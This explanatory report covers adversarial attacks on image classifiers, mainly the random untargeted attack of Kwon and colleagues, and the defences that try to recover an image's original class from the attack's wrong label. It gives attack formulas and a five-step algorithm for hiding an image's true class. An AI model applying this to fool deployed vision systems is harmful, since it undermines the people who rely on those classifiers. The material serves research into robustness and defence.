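# Defending image classifiers against random untargeted adversarial attacks: what patterns in an attack reveal, and what is left when the attacker removes them

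## What is an adversarial example, and what can be random about one?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The best-studied cases are images. An image classifier is usually a neural network that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. For most pictures it labels correctly, there is another that looks almost identical but that it labels wrongly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In one demonstration, they altered a set of unrelated photographs so slightly that a person could hardly tell, and AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled every one an ostrich.

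An attacker who only wants the classifier to make an error can use whichever wrong label is easiest to reach. This report is about defending against an attacker who also wants to hide what the image originally showed, and who can do so by picking the wrong label at random. Most of the experiments use three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits, ten classes), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs, ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs, a thousand classes).

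### Scores and boundaries

To a classifier, an image $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. An MNIST digit has 784 of them and a CIFAR-10 photograph 3,072. The network turns the list into one raw score per class. Researchers call these scores logits and write $Z(x)_i$ for the logit of class $i$. A final step, the softmax, converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

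$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The classifier's answer, $C(x)$, is the class with the largest value. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability. For instance, logits of 10, 8 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.00004. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The score gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest scores, which is 2 in logits in this example.

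Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, define the decision boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ as the set of inputs for which the two scores are equal. An image that the network labels $y$ therefore lies in a region separated from neighbouring classes by these boundaries, and an attack moves the image across one of them. With ten classes, the region has at most nine boundaries. They lie at different distances from the image, and some classes may share no boundary with $y$.

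### Perturbations, budgets and access

The change that the attacker adds is the perturbation, $\delta$, and the adversarial example is $x' = x + \delta$, with every pixel value still between 0 and 1. Two ways of measuring $\delta$ dominate the literature:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The $L_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, and the number means little without its norm. A common $L_\infty$ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets every value change by up to about 3 per cent of its range. If all 3,072 values change by that much, the perturbation's $L_2$ norm is about 1.74.

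Neither norm matches human perception well. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that norm limits describe real attackers poorly, but keeps them because they are precise and because a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. A budget can also be too large to be meaningful. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into plain grey.

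The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. With white-box access, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute how each pixel affects each score. Black-box access varies. The attacker may see all the scores for a submitted image or only the winning label, and the number of queries may be limited. An attacker without the model can also train a substitute and attack that with white-box access. The resulting adversarial examples often fool the original model too.

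### Any wrong class, or a chosen one

An untargeted attack looks for the smallest perturbation that gives any wrong answer:

$$\min_\delta \lVert\delta\rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) \neq y$$

A targeted attack fixes a wrong class $t$ beforehand and replaces the condition with $C(x+\delta) = t$. Every solution to the targeted problem also solves the untargeted one, so the best untargeted perturbation is never larger than the best targeted one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the untargeted attack as a shortcut for running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result, though the shortcut sometimes fails to find that result. Because many untargeted attacks lower the score of the correct class, whereas targeted ones raise the score of another, Carlini and colleagues recommend trying both.

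Both problems ask for the smallest $\delta$. A second family of attacks fixes the budget and asks how much damage fits inside it:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(x+\delta, y)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, the quantity that training pushes down. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class $y$, so a high loss means a confident mistake. The simplest attack of this family is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells the attacker whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, and then moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

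$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, this single step made one network misclassify 89.4 per cent of test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps in place of one large one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the main tool of their experiments:

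$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^k,y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any pixel that has changed by more than $\varepsilon$ back to the limit. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses, and the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD was still the standard benchmark attack at the end of 2025, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

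To aim either method at a class $t$, the attacker lowers $J(x', t)$ instead of raising $J(x', y)$. Taking many steps makes such an attack far more successful. When Carlini and Wagner picked target classes at random on ImageNet, the one-step method made the classifier choose the target class for 2 per cent of images, and the many-step version did so for 99 per cent.

### Finding the smallest perturbation

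DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, is untargeted and treats the network as if it were linear near the image. Under that assumption the distance from $x$ to the boundary with class $k$ has a closed form, written here with logits:

$$d_k = \frac{|Z(x)_k - Z(x)_y|}{\lVert \nabla Z(x)_k - \nabla Z(x)_y \rVert_2}$$

The numerator is how far the score of class $k$ trails that of the correct class. The denominator is how fast the best possible move closes that gap. The easiest wrong class to reach need not be the one with the second-highest score. Suppose the runner-up trails by 2 and gains 4 per unit of distance, while the third-placed class trails by 3 but gains 10. Dividing gives distances of 0.5 and 0.3, so the attack moves toward the third-placed class.

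DeepFool steps to the nearest estimated boundary, recomputes the estimates there, and repeats until the label changes. It then enlarges the total perturbation by 2 per cent to make sure the image has crossed the boundary. This greedy procedure is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, but the ones it finds are small. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, they averaged 0.19 per cent of the image's $L_2$ norm, against 4.7 per cent for FGSM. The comparison somewhat disadvantages FGSM, which is suited to the $L_\infty$ norm and had to use one $\varepsilon$ for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90 per cent of them.

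The Carlini–Wagner attack is slower and more exact. It is targeted, and it folds the condition $C(x+\delta)=t$ into the quantity to minimise:

$$\min_\delta \; \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

While some other class outscores $t$, $f$ is positive and the optimiser reduces the gap. Once $t$ leads by the confidence margin $\kappa$, $f$ stops falling, and the optimiser can improve the objective only by shrinking $\delta$. At $\kappa = 0$ the attack settles just past the boundary, where the top two scores nearly tie. At $\kappa = 20$ it continues until the target's logit is 20 above every other, which requires a larger perturbation. The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and the attack finds a suitable value by bisection. A change of variables keeps the pixels between 0 and 1.

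Carlini and Wagner chose this loss from seven candidates, whose results differed in quality by up to a factor of three. On CIFAR-10, their attack always succeeded and needed an average $L_2$ perturbation of 0.17 to reach the easiest wrong class, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. It was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier $L_2$ attacks, but still took minutes at most.

### Four things that can be random

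Chance enters these attacks at several points, and papers use the word "random" for all of them.

An attack's starting point can be random. PGD usually begins from a random position inside the budget, because a search that starts exactly at the original image can get stuck. Smallest-perturbation attacks also use random starts. The method in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), a successor to DeepFool, restarts from random points half as far from the original image as the best adversarial example so far. A random start changes the path of the search but not the attacker's goal.

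"Random" can also describe the search itself. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) presents a black-box attack that uses only the classifier's scores, not its gradients. At each iteration it proposes a colour change in a square patch at a random position, and keeps the change only if it lowers the correct class's score relative to the highest-scoring other class. The squares shrink as the search goes on. Only the proposals are random, and Andriushchenko and colleagues explicitly distinguish the method from drawing random points inside the budget and hoping for an error.

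Random noise causes errors only by chance, which makes it a poor attack. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits whose pixels range from 0 to 1. People could hardly read the resulting images, but the network still classified 51 per cent of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero.

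The reason is the number of dimensions. If a score is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights $w_i$, a perturbation changes it by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ gives every $\delta_i$ size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as its weight, so all the terms add up and the score moves by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The signs in noise are random, so the terms mostly cancel. The average effect is zero, and the typical effect is only about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$ if the weights are of similar size. With $n = 3{,}072$, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $m = 0.01$, the attacker moves the score by 0.96 and the noise moves it by about 0.017. The ratio is about $\sqrt{n}$, roughly 55, and grows with image size.

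In $d$ dimensions, a random direction runs almost entirely along the nearest boundary, with only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length pointing towards it. Random noise therefore has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues proved that this also holds for non-linear classifiers, provided the boundaries between pairs of classes are nearly flat. For their ImageNet networks, the factor is about 400. An attacker confined to a randomly chosen 1 per cent of the dimensions, but free to pick the best perturbation within them, needs only ten times the minimum. They tested this intermediate case on four combinations of network and dataset, and the measured distances averaged within 10 per cent of the prediction.

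*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses a classifier's error rate in random noise to predict how close the nearest adversarial example is. Suppose a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 misclassifies 1 per cent of images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. A typical noisy image lies 5.54 from the original in $L_2$ distance, but the error rate implies that the nearest error is only 0.23 away, more than twenty times closer. For most test images, real networks were close to the linear prediction. On this account, roughly any classifier that noise fools even occasionally should be expected to have adversarial examples nearby.

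The networks' linearity is less settled. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the strict form of that claim and rejected it. It found that an image and its FGSM counterpart do not lie on the same linear piece of the network, and that the network bends more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. These findings don't contradict the $\sqrt{d}$ result, which requires nearly flat decision boundaries but not a linear network.

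That leaves the random wrong class, and from here on it is what "random" means. In a random untargeted attack the attacker draws a class $r$ at random from all the classes except the correct one, and then solves

$$\min_\delta \lVert\delta\rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = r$$

Technically this is a targeted attack, but it counts as untargeted because the attacker doesn't care what $r$ is and draws a new one for every image. Carlini and Wagner had already used such draws, under the name "average case", to measure how hard a typical target is to reach. *Random Untargeted Adversarial Example on Deep Neural Network* (2018), by Hyun Kwon and colleagues, used them to conceal the original class. Only the label is random. An optimiser still computes the perturbation, so the attack avoids the $\sqrt{d}$ penalty that makes noise harmless.

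## Do ordinary attacks land on predictable wrong classes, and can a defender work back from them?

An ordinary untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, but most attacked images of a handwritten 7 end up classified as one of only a few of the nine other digits. Kwon and colleagues called this tendency "pattern vulnerability" in *Random Untargeted Adversarial Example on Deep Neural Network*; a plainer name is the class pattern. They worried that it might help a defender. If sevens usually turn into nines, a suspicious 9 may well have started as a 7.

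### How strong the pattern is

Kwon and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on 100 images of each MNIST digit, counting any wrong answer as a success, and tabulated the results in a confusion matrix, which shows how often each original class turned into each wrong one. For every digit, a few wrong classes received far more than an even share of the images. A 7, for example, tends to become a 9. An even spread would put about 11 of the 100 images in each wrong class, give or take three, so chance is a poor explanation for large clusters. The classifier was accurate on unaltered test digits, labelling 99.25 per cent of them correctly.

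*Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives fuller numbers for an MNIST classifier attacked with 40 steps of PGD at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3. The attack made the classifier label 77 per cent of threes as fives, 66 per cent of sixes as fives and 54 per cent of fours as nines. The wrong labels were most spread out for twos, but 26 per cent of twos were still labelled as sevens. Averaged over the ten digits, the most common wrong class received 46 per cent of the adversarial examples, about four times the 11 per cent it would receive if they were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes.

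The two experiments gave different results for the 7, however. In Zheng and colleagues' table, 39 per cent of sevens became threes and only 23 per cent became nines. The experiments used different networks and different attacks. Carlini–Wagner minimises the perturbation, whereas PGD keeps it within a fixed limit. Both experiments found a strong pattern, but a defender who used the table from one to work back from the attacks in the other would often guess wrong.

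Cats and dogs are the clearest case on CIFAR-10. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (Hou, Han and Li, 2023) covers them in an analysis headed "Untargeted Adversaries are Targeted". Under a 20-step PGD attack, a normally trained classifier labelled almost half the dogs as cats and over 40 per cent of the cats as dogs.

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) report the largest measurement in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*. They started with 19,025 images that seven networks all classified correctly. They made adversarial examples on one network, tried them on the others, and collected 289,244 that fooled a second network. In 71.1 per cent of these cases, the second network's prediction was one of the four wrong classes, out of 999, that it had ranked highest for the unaltered image. In 59.6 per cent, it was one of the top two wrong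 classes.

Adversarial examples also land in related classes more often than an even spread would predict. Of the examples made from canine images, 84.6 per cent were classified as another canine, usually a different breed of dog. ImageNet has 130 canine classes, so an even spread would have given about 13 per cent. For birds, with 59 classes, the figure was 71.4 per cent. It was much lower for small groups. Aircraft, with four classes, had a figure of 15.4 per cent, though that is still about fifty times the even share.

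Ozbulak and colleagues aimed each example at a chosen class on the first network, then counted the cases where the second network gave some other wrong answer, so these were not quite ordinary untargeted attacks. This matters for an attacker who picks a class at random but can only work on a substitute model. The chosen class often fails to carry over to the real model, and these results suggest that the real model then misclassifies the image as one of the usual neighbouring classes.

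### Why the wrong classes cluster

The wrong classes are predictable mostly because of the geometry of the decision boundaries. An attack that minimises the perturbation crosses the nearest boundary, and images of the same class tend to have the same neighbouring classes, so they usually cross into the same few.

The effect is clearest with DeepFool. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, ran it on 10,000 correctly classified ImageNet images with four networks. It almost always swapped the top two classes, and it never pushed the original class below third place. Their version of the Carlini–Wagner attack behaved much the same way.

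*On the reversibility of adversarial attacks* (Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2022) found a looser version of this on Places365, a dataset of photographs in 365 scene categories. Depending on the network, DeepFool moved 66 to 73 per cent of images to the class the network had ranked second, and 92 to 97 per cent to one of the four classes ranked second to fifth. Untargeted FGSM moved only 30 to 41 per cent to the second-ranked class, and 58 to 74 per cent to one of those four.

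FGSM and PGD don't minimise distance, so their preference for certain classes needs a slightly different explanation. It lies in the gradient they follow. For the usual loss, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x J(x,y) = \sum_{j \neq y} F(x)_j \big(\nabla_x Z(x)_j - \nabla_x Z(x)_y\big)$$

Each term in the sum is the direction that raises the score of one wrong class $j$ relative to the correct class $y$, weighted by the probability the network already gives to $j$. Suppose a network gives a picture of a dog 0.90 for dog, 0.08 for cat and 0.02 for the other eight classes together. The cat direction then has 80 per cent of the total weight, even though the attack is untargeted. A step in that direction usually raises the cat probability, which gives the cat direction more weight in the next step.

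Hou and colleagues derived a simplified form of this gradient, which omits the correct class's own term, and drew the same conclusion. They also confirmed that the final layer's weight vectors have nearly the same length for all classes. Attacked dog images are therefore classified as cats because the network's internal representations of the two animals are close together, not merely because the cat class has larger weights.

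The wrong class depends on which classes the classifier treats as similar, and these are often but not always similar in meaning. Mopuri and colleagues give an example in which DeepFool led a network to confuse brain coral with jackfruit, which has a similar bumpy texture but is otherwise unrelated. Ozbulak and colleagues' data contain a stronger case. Of the adversarial examples made from ImageNet's twelve "mechanism" classes, only 1.6 per cent became another mechanism, close to the share expected if they had spread evenly across all the wrong classes. Yet 63.8 per cent landed in the second network's top five classes for the original image. The network's own ranking therefore predicted the wrong class well, even though the group name was no help.

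On average, the similarity of class names helps predict which wrong class an attack will reach. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) used language models, and models trained on both text and images, to rank ImageNet classes by the similarity of their names. Across three vision networks and five attacks, the rankings predicted well which target classes would be easy or hard to reach. The rankings were meant to standardise tests of targeted attacks, but a defender could also use them to build a rough confusion table without having seen the attack.

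*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about how the images of each class are distributed, the ratio between the perturbation size needed to reach a chosen class and the size needed to reach any wrong class tends to one as the number of pixels grows. The nearest class may then be only slightly closer than the others, which puts some strain on the distance explanation. The pattern can still survive, because an attack that minimises distance lands on the nearest class however small the difference. But the theorem casts doubt on the idea that avoiding the pattern must require a much larger perturbation.

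### Working back with Bayes' rule

The confusion table gives $P(r \mid y)$, the probability that an attack on original class $y$ ends at wrong class $r$. A defender wants the reverse, $P(y \mid r)$. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

$$P(y \mid r) = \frac{P(r \mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_k P(r \mid k)\,P(k)}$$

Here $P(y)$ is the prior, the share of attacked images that belong to class $y$ before anyone looks at the output.

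Take an illustration with invented numbers. The classifier outputs 9, the defender knows that the image is adversarial, and all originals are equally likely. The attack turns 60 per cent of sevens into nines, 50 per cent of fours, and 5 per cent of each of the seven other digits. Equal priors cancel, so the probability that the original was a 7 is

$$P(7 \mid 9) = \frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.50 + 7 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.60}{1.45} \approx 0.41$$

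The 4 gets 34 per cent and each remaining digit about 3 per cent. If the attack spread its wrong classes uniformly, every digit except 9 would get 11 per cent. The defender's best guess, 7, is right nearly four times as often as it would be under a uniform attack, though still less than half the time. A defender who can act on two candidates does better, because the original is a 7 or a 4 about 76 per cent of the time.

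The defender's best guess can change with how common each digit is among the attacked images (the prior). If fours were twice as common as any other digit, the probability that the original was a 4 would rise to 51 per cent and the probability that it was a 7 would fall to 31 per cent. An attacker can therefore change the best guess by mostly attacking one kind of image, even with the same attack method.

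If we replace the invented percentages with those Zheng and colleagues measured, and assume all digits are equally likely to be attacked, an image misclassified as a 9 was most probably a 4 (37 per cent). The next most likely original is a 5, at 27 per cent, while the probability of a 7 is only 15 per cent. The table below shows the results of the same calculation for every digit.

| Digit | As the original: most common wrong class | As the output: most likely original |
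|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 (39%) | 6 (62%) |
| 1 | 7 (33%) | 2 (45%) |
| 2 | 7 (26%) | 0 (28%) |
| 3 | 5 (77%) | 7 (24%) |
| 4 | 9 (54%) | 9 (50%) |
| 5 | 9 (39%) | 3 (38%) |
| 6 | 5 (66%) | 0 (63%) |
| 7 | 3 (39%) | 1 (35%) |
| 8 | 3 (38%) | 1 (24%) |
| 9 | 4 (48%) | 4 (37%) |

A defender who always picks the most likely original class is right about 37 per cent of the time. That is well above the 11 per cent expected by chance, but below the 46 per cent achieved by someone who knows the original and has to predict the wrong class. The gap arises because several digits tend to be misclassified as the same wrong digit. Threes and sixes both tend to become fives, and a fifth of all the adversarial examples are classified as fives. So although 77 per cent of threes become fives, only 38 per cent of those fives were threes. The original is even harder to identify when the output is a three, since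 it is almost equally likely to have been a seven, a five or an eight.

### How much the wrong label is worth

The success rate of the best guess ignores everything below first place. Mutual information counts the whole distribution. It measures how much the wrong class $R$ reduces uncertainty about the original class $Y$, on average:

$$I(Y;R) = \sum_{y}\sum_{r} P(y)\,P(r \mid y)\,\log_2 \frac{P(r \mid y)}{P(r)}$$

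Mutual information is measured in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Ten equally likely digits carry $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits of uncertainty, so the wrong label can provide at most that much information about the original class. It would provide the full amount if each original class always changed to a different wrong class, with all sevens becoming 9, all fours becoming 2, and so on. If the wrong class were unrelated to the original, the mutual information would be zero.

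In Zheng and colleagues' table, the wrong label gives about 1.04 bits of information about the original digit, a little under a third of the maximum. If the wrong label is drawn uniformly from the nine wrong classes, it still gives 0.15 bits because it rules out one digit, so an adversarial example labelled 9 did not start as a 9. With a thousand classes, ruling out one gives only about 0.0014 bits.

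Wrong classes can cluster heavily and still have almost no mutual information with the original classes, if images from every class get the same wrong label. *Almost for Free* (2026) reports an untargeted attack that passes images through a small filter, optimised on 1,000 examples. Against a ResNet trained on ImageNet, with light distortion, 39.1 per cent of the successful attacks produced the label "window screen". An even spread would give each class 0.1 per cent. But if the successes came equally from all thousand original classes, no single class could account for more than about one in 390 of those window screens. The label is therefore strong evidence that someone has used this attack, but very weak evidence of what the picture showed. Its value as evidence of the attack also goes out of date quickly, because the most common label changes with the distortion. At a stronger distortion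 it was "swing", with 20.1 per cent, and the two lists of five top classes had no member in common.

Universal perturbations, which add the same change to every image, behave similarly. Mopuri and colleagues attacked 50,000 images this way on GoogLeNet and found that the outputs covered only 17 per cent of the classes, which they call sinks. Sinks make it harder to work back to the original class, so the attacks most useful to a defender are those that send different original classes to different neighbouring ones.

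### Decoders that researchers have built

Kwon and colleagues argued that a defender might be able to recover the original class from the pattern, but they did not build a decoder. Li and colleagues built one four years later. Their method, Prediction Reversal from the Adversarial Class (PRAC), predicts the original class from the wrong label alone. The defender first attacks a set of known images and groups the results by the class they land on. For each group, PRAC averages the probabilities that the classifier gave to the unaltered images, with a small correction for groups with few images. When a new adversarial example lands on the same wrong class, PRAC predicts the class with the highest average. If the classifier were completely confident about every unaltered image, this would amount to counting how many images of each original class landed there, which is Bayes' rule with the priors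 taken from the sample.

Using untargeted FGSM on MNIST, Li and colleagues built the table from the training images and tested it on 10,000 others. In 40.15 per cent of cases, PRAC recovered the class that the classifier had given the unaltered image, against 11.11 per cent for a random guess. That is close to the 37 per cent implied by Zheng and colleagues' table, although they used a different attack and network.

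The Places365 experiment was harder, with 365 classes. It also included an attack with a randomly chosen target class. Li and colleagues used 18,250 images to build the table and another 18,250 to test it. The ranges below cover three networks.

| How the attack chose the wrong class | Original class recovered | Original class among top five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, nearest boundary | 15.5–18.7% | 38.1–44.5% |
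| FGSM, any wrong class | 15.8–16.3% | 37.3–37.7% |
| FGSM, least likely class | 6.0–6.1% | 17.9–18.2% |
| FGSM, random class | 0.15–0.31% | 1.4–1.5% |
| Blind guess | 0.27% | 1.4% |

PRAC did about sixty times better than a blind guess against ordinary untargeted attacks, but no better than a blind guess when the attacker chose the wrong class at random. This is direct evidence for Kwon and colleagues' central idea that choosing the wrong class at random removes the information its label gives about the original class.

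In the least-likely-class row, PRAC recovered the original class over twenty times as often as chance would, even though that attack deliberately pushes the image toward the class the classifier considered least likely. This was possible because the least likely class also depends on the original class. To hide the original class, the attacker has to choose a wrong class that doesn't depend on it.

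An attacker can weaken the pattern without choosing the wrong class at random. When Li and colleagues required FGSM to raise the wrong class's probability to at least 0.9, recovery on one network fell from 15.8 to 8.3 per cent. Their explanation is that the attack often can't reach such high confidence in its usual class, so it ends up in another.

A more complex decoder uses the image as well as the label. In *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to produce a separate conversion table for each input. For CIFAR-10 this is a ten-by-ten matrix $T(x)$ whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an image labelled $i$ really belongs to class $j$. The defence multiplies the classifier's probabilities by this matrix and chooses the class with the highest resulting probability.

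Five attacks made without knowledge of the decoder each cut the original classifier's accuracy to zero, and the decoder brought it back to between 78 and 81 per cent. Some of that recovery probably has little to do with the class pattern. The decoder sees the whole image, so it can recognise a dog directly, and the experiment does not separate that ability from what it learned about the wrong classes that attacked dog images usually land in.

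The advantage mostly disappeared when the attacker attacked the classifier and decoder together. Zhou and colleagues trained both networks jointly on adversarial examples, and accuracy was 44.8 per cent under 40-step PGD and 39.4 per cent under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Training the classifier on adversarial examples without the decoder gave 42.4 and 39.0 per cent.

### What the defender has to know first

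All these methods need examples of the attack, or of one that behaves like it. *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (2019) describes a defence trained to infer the original class from the scores of an adversarial example. A version trained on PGD coped fairly well with DeepFool, but one trained on DeepFool failed on PGD. DeepFool stops just past the nearest boundary and leaves the original class with a high score, so the defence had learned to look for that score. PGD pushes the original class's score much lower.

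Changing the classifier seems to do less harm than changing the attack. When Zhou and colleagues attached a decoder trained for one network to another, accuracy against PGD fell from 81 to 72 per cent, with an attacker unaware of the decoder. Networks trained on the same images seem to confuse many of the same classes. A defender may therefore be able to use a table from a similar model, but assuming the wrong attack is riskier, and the attacker chooses which attack to use.

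The defender also has to know whether an input is adversarial, which decoding does not establish. With the figures in the invented table, if the classifier is perfect on unaltered digits and one input in a hundred is adversarial, an image classified as 9 has a 98.6 per cent chance of being an ordinary 9. Changing the output to 7 would nearly always turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Let $a$ be the defender's estimate, before seeing the label, of the probability that an input is adversarial. If all digits are equally common, a clean 9 has probability $0.1(1-a)$, and a 7 disguised as a 9 has probability $0.1 \times 0.60 \times a$. The second is larger only when $a$ exceeds 0.625. Unless other evidence raises $a$ above that threshold, the defender's best policy is to keep the label 9. A flatter table raises this threshold. If the wrong class were drawn uniformly, $a$ would have to exceed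 0.9, and the defender would still have nine equally likely candidates for the true class.

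## How does a random untargeted attack work, and what does it cost the attacker?

An attacker can flatten the confusion table by drawing the wrong class at random before the attack begins. Kwon and colleagues first presented this idea in *Fooling a Neural Network in Military Environments*, at a military communications conference in October 2018. They expanded it that December in *Random Untargeted Adversarial Example on Deep Neural Network*, with the example of a U-turn sign altered so that an enemy vehicle misclassifies it as another sign, picked at random. The method slightly modifies the Carlini–Wagner attack. Its main drawback is that it needs a larger perturbation, because the class drawn is usually not the easiest one to reach.

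### The algorithm

The attacker needs the image $x$, its correct class $y$ and white-box access to the classifier. The attack then has five steps:

1. Draw a class $r$ at random from all the classes except $y$.
2. Start with $\delta = 0$, so that $x'$ is the original image.
3. Compute the logits of $x'$ and, from them, the loss below.
4. Change $\delta$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and set $x' = x + \delta$.
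5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times, then return $x'$.

The loss adds the size of the perturbation to a penalty for not yet having reached $r$:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert\delta\rVert + c \cdot g(x'), \qquad g(x') = \max_{i \neq r} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_r$$

The term $g$ is the Carlini–Wagner penalty with $r$ as the target. It is positive while another class scores higher than $r$ and negative once $r$ scores highest. For an ordinary untargeted attack, *Rapid Misclassification Sample Generation Attack on Deep Neural Network* (Kwon, Park and Kim, 2020) defines $g$ as $Z(x')_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z(x')_i$, which is negative once any other class scores higher than $y$.

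Suppose a network gives an image of a 7 a logit of 12 for class 7, 8 for class 9 and 3 for class 2, and the attacker has randomly drawn class 2 as the target. Then $g$ is $12 - 3 = 9$. Some steps later, the logits are 7 for class 7, 7.5 for class 9 and 7 for class 2. An ordinary untargeted attack could stop here, because the network now classifies the image as a 9. The random untargeted attack must continue until class 2 has the highest logit.

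The constant $c$ sets how much weight the loss gives to lowering $g$ relative to limiting distortion. If reaching $r$ takes a perturbation of size 2 and lowers $g$ from 9 to 0, the loss falls only if $9c$ is greater than 2, so $c$ must be above about 0.22. Kwon and colleagues start with $c = 1$ and minimise the loss with Adam, a common form of gradient descent, using 500 iterations for MNIST and 6,000 for CIFAR-10.

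As printed, their $g$ omits the lower limit of $-\kappa$ that the Carlini–Wagner loss has. Without that limit, the loss would keep pushing $r$ further ahead, adding distortion for no benefit. Their measured perturbations are about as large as those a standard Carlini–Wagner attack needs, so their code probably kept the limit.

### What the experiments found

Kwon and colleagues attacked two classifiers. One was the small convolutional network, trained on MNIST, that they had used in their ordinary attack. The other was VGG19, a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, which had 91.24 per cent accuracy on unaltered test images. For each dataset, they made one adversarial example from each of 1,000 randomly chosen test images. The classifier assigned every example to the class they had drawn at random for it.

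A success rate of 100 per cent is not very impressive here, because the method doesn't limit the size of the perturbation. An attacker with white-box access can therefore nearly always reach the chosen class eventually, though a class that is harder to reach requires more distortion.

The confusion tables were close to even on both datasets, which is expected if the draws are uniform and every attack succeeds, because the tables then only record the draws. Li and colleagues provide better evidence that the label no longer helps. Their decoder did no better than a blind guess against randomly drawn classes.

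Kwon and colleagues also tested whether people could see the effect of the attack. They were partly interested in steganography, the hiding of messages inside ordinary-looking files. Here the message would be the wrong class, which only a machine can read. Thirty students and researchers from the Korea Military Academy and Kongju National University looked at 100 original images and 100 adversarial examples. They named the class they saw, then tried to name the class hidden in each adversarial example. There were nine possible hidden classes, so a random guess would be right 11.1 per cent of the time.

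On CIFAR-10, people identified the hidden class no more often than chance. On MNIST they did about 3 percentage points better than chance, although the abstract describes the detection rate as equal to random selection. That difference may be luck, since 100 images could easily produce one of that size if people tended to give the same answer for the same image.

People could still easily see the original class. They recognised it 2.2 per cent less often on the altered MNIST digits than on the originals, and about 85 per cent of the time on both altered and original CIFAR-10 images. The attack therefore hides the original class only from someone who has the classifier's label and doesn't look at the picture. The researchers acknowledge a drawback in using the attack for steganography, which is that a sender who wants to convey a particular class has to choose it, so the class is no longer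 random.

### How large the perturbations really were

The abstract gives the "minimum distortion" as 1.99 on MNIST and 42.32 on CIFAR-10. These are averages. The attack looks for the smallest perturbation for each image, and the results vary widely from one image to the next:

| Distortion over 1,000 examples | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.99 | 42.32 |
| Standard deviation | 0.713 | 24.58 |
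| Smallest | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| Largest | 5.494 | 177.4 |

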